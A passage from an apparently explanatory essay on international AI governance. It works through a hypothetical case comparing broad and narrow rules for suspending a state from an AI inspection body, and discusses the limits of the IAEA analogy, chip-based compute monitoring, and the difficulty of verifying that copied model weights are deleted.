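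| Before a vote | No requirement | Inspectors report a breach and the state misses a 30-day deadline |
| Majority | More than half of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Penalty | Loss of vote, chips, model access and research together | Loss of vote and new chips |
| Inspection | A duty of membership, which a state can end at once | A separate agreement with a year's notice |

Under the broad rules, 20 members vote to suspend the state, 12 vote against and 8 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 17 of the 32 remaining votes are enough to suspend it. The state loses every benefit and withdraws the next day, which ends the inspectors' right to visit.

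A two-thirds requirement would have prevented the suspension, since it would have needed 22 votes.

Under the narrow rules there is no vote, because the inspectors have no breach to report. Inspection continues at all 30 sites. The 20 governments that wanted suspension have to respond outside the body, perhaps with sanctions of their own. Some may stop paying their dues in protest, as the United States did at the IAEA in 1982, and the loss of funding could also weaken inspection.

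Suppose the state then retaliates against the sanctions by closing four of its data centres to inspectors. The inspectors report a breach, and the state ignores the deadline. Several governments are willing to punish the state for this breach even though they would not punish it for the war.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Needed | Data centres still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad rules, after the invasion | 20 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 0 of 30 |
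| Narrow rules, after the invasion | No vote | – | – | – | 30 of 30 |
| Narrow rules, after the state closes four sites | 27 | 8 | 5 | 24 | 26 of 30 |

The state can now regain its vote and its chip supply by reopening four buildings. It might close the other 26 instead, and no charter can prevent that. But it would be breaking an agreement that is still in force, and it would have something to gain by reopening them.

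The narrow rules have a drawback, because the invader keeps attending meetings for some time as though nothing had happened. Members who find that intolerable could bar it from leadership posts without affecting inspections.

### Where the comparison fails

The IAEA can lose a member and still have many nuclear plants to inspect, but only a few states can build the most capable AI systems, with the United States and China in the lead. If either left, an AI body would lose much of its purpose, so the other members could rarely risk suspending one of them.

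A suspended state might also have another body to turn to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, suggests that AI governance may develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions. Governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. A state that lost its rights in a Western-led body could go to WAICO for training and technology, and a state suspended from WAICO could equally go to a Western-led body.

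Private companies do most frontier AI development. Suspending a government may therefore punish companies that had no part in its conduct, or have little effect on a company that can move its work abroad. Cloud providers could check customers who rent computing power, much as banks check their customers under FATF's standards. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer that owns its chips may not go through any such intermediary.

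*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how ICAO and the IMO combine standards, oversight, accident investigation and audits, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". Inspection is perhaps the clearest example. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check the amount against a state's records, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original intact. Most proposals therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

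Counting chips will not catch everything. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But they concede that a small team working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary hardware.

Because models are easy to copy, readmitting a suspended state is also harder. Syria could hand over bombs for inspectors to destroy, but a state that had trained a forbidden model could delete it in front of them and keep another copy. Members would have no proof that the model was gone when they decided whether to readmit the state, and the decision would be riskier if inspectors had been shut out for any period.
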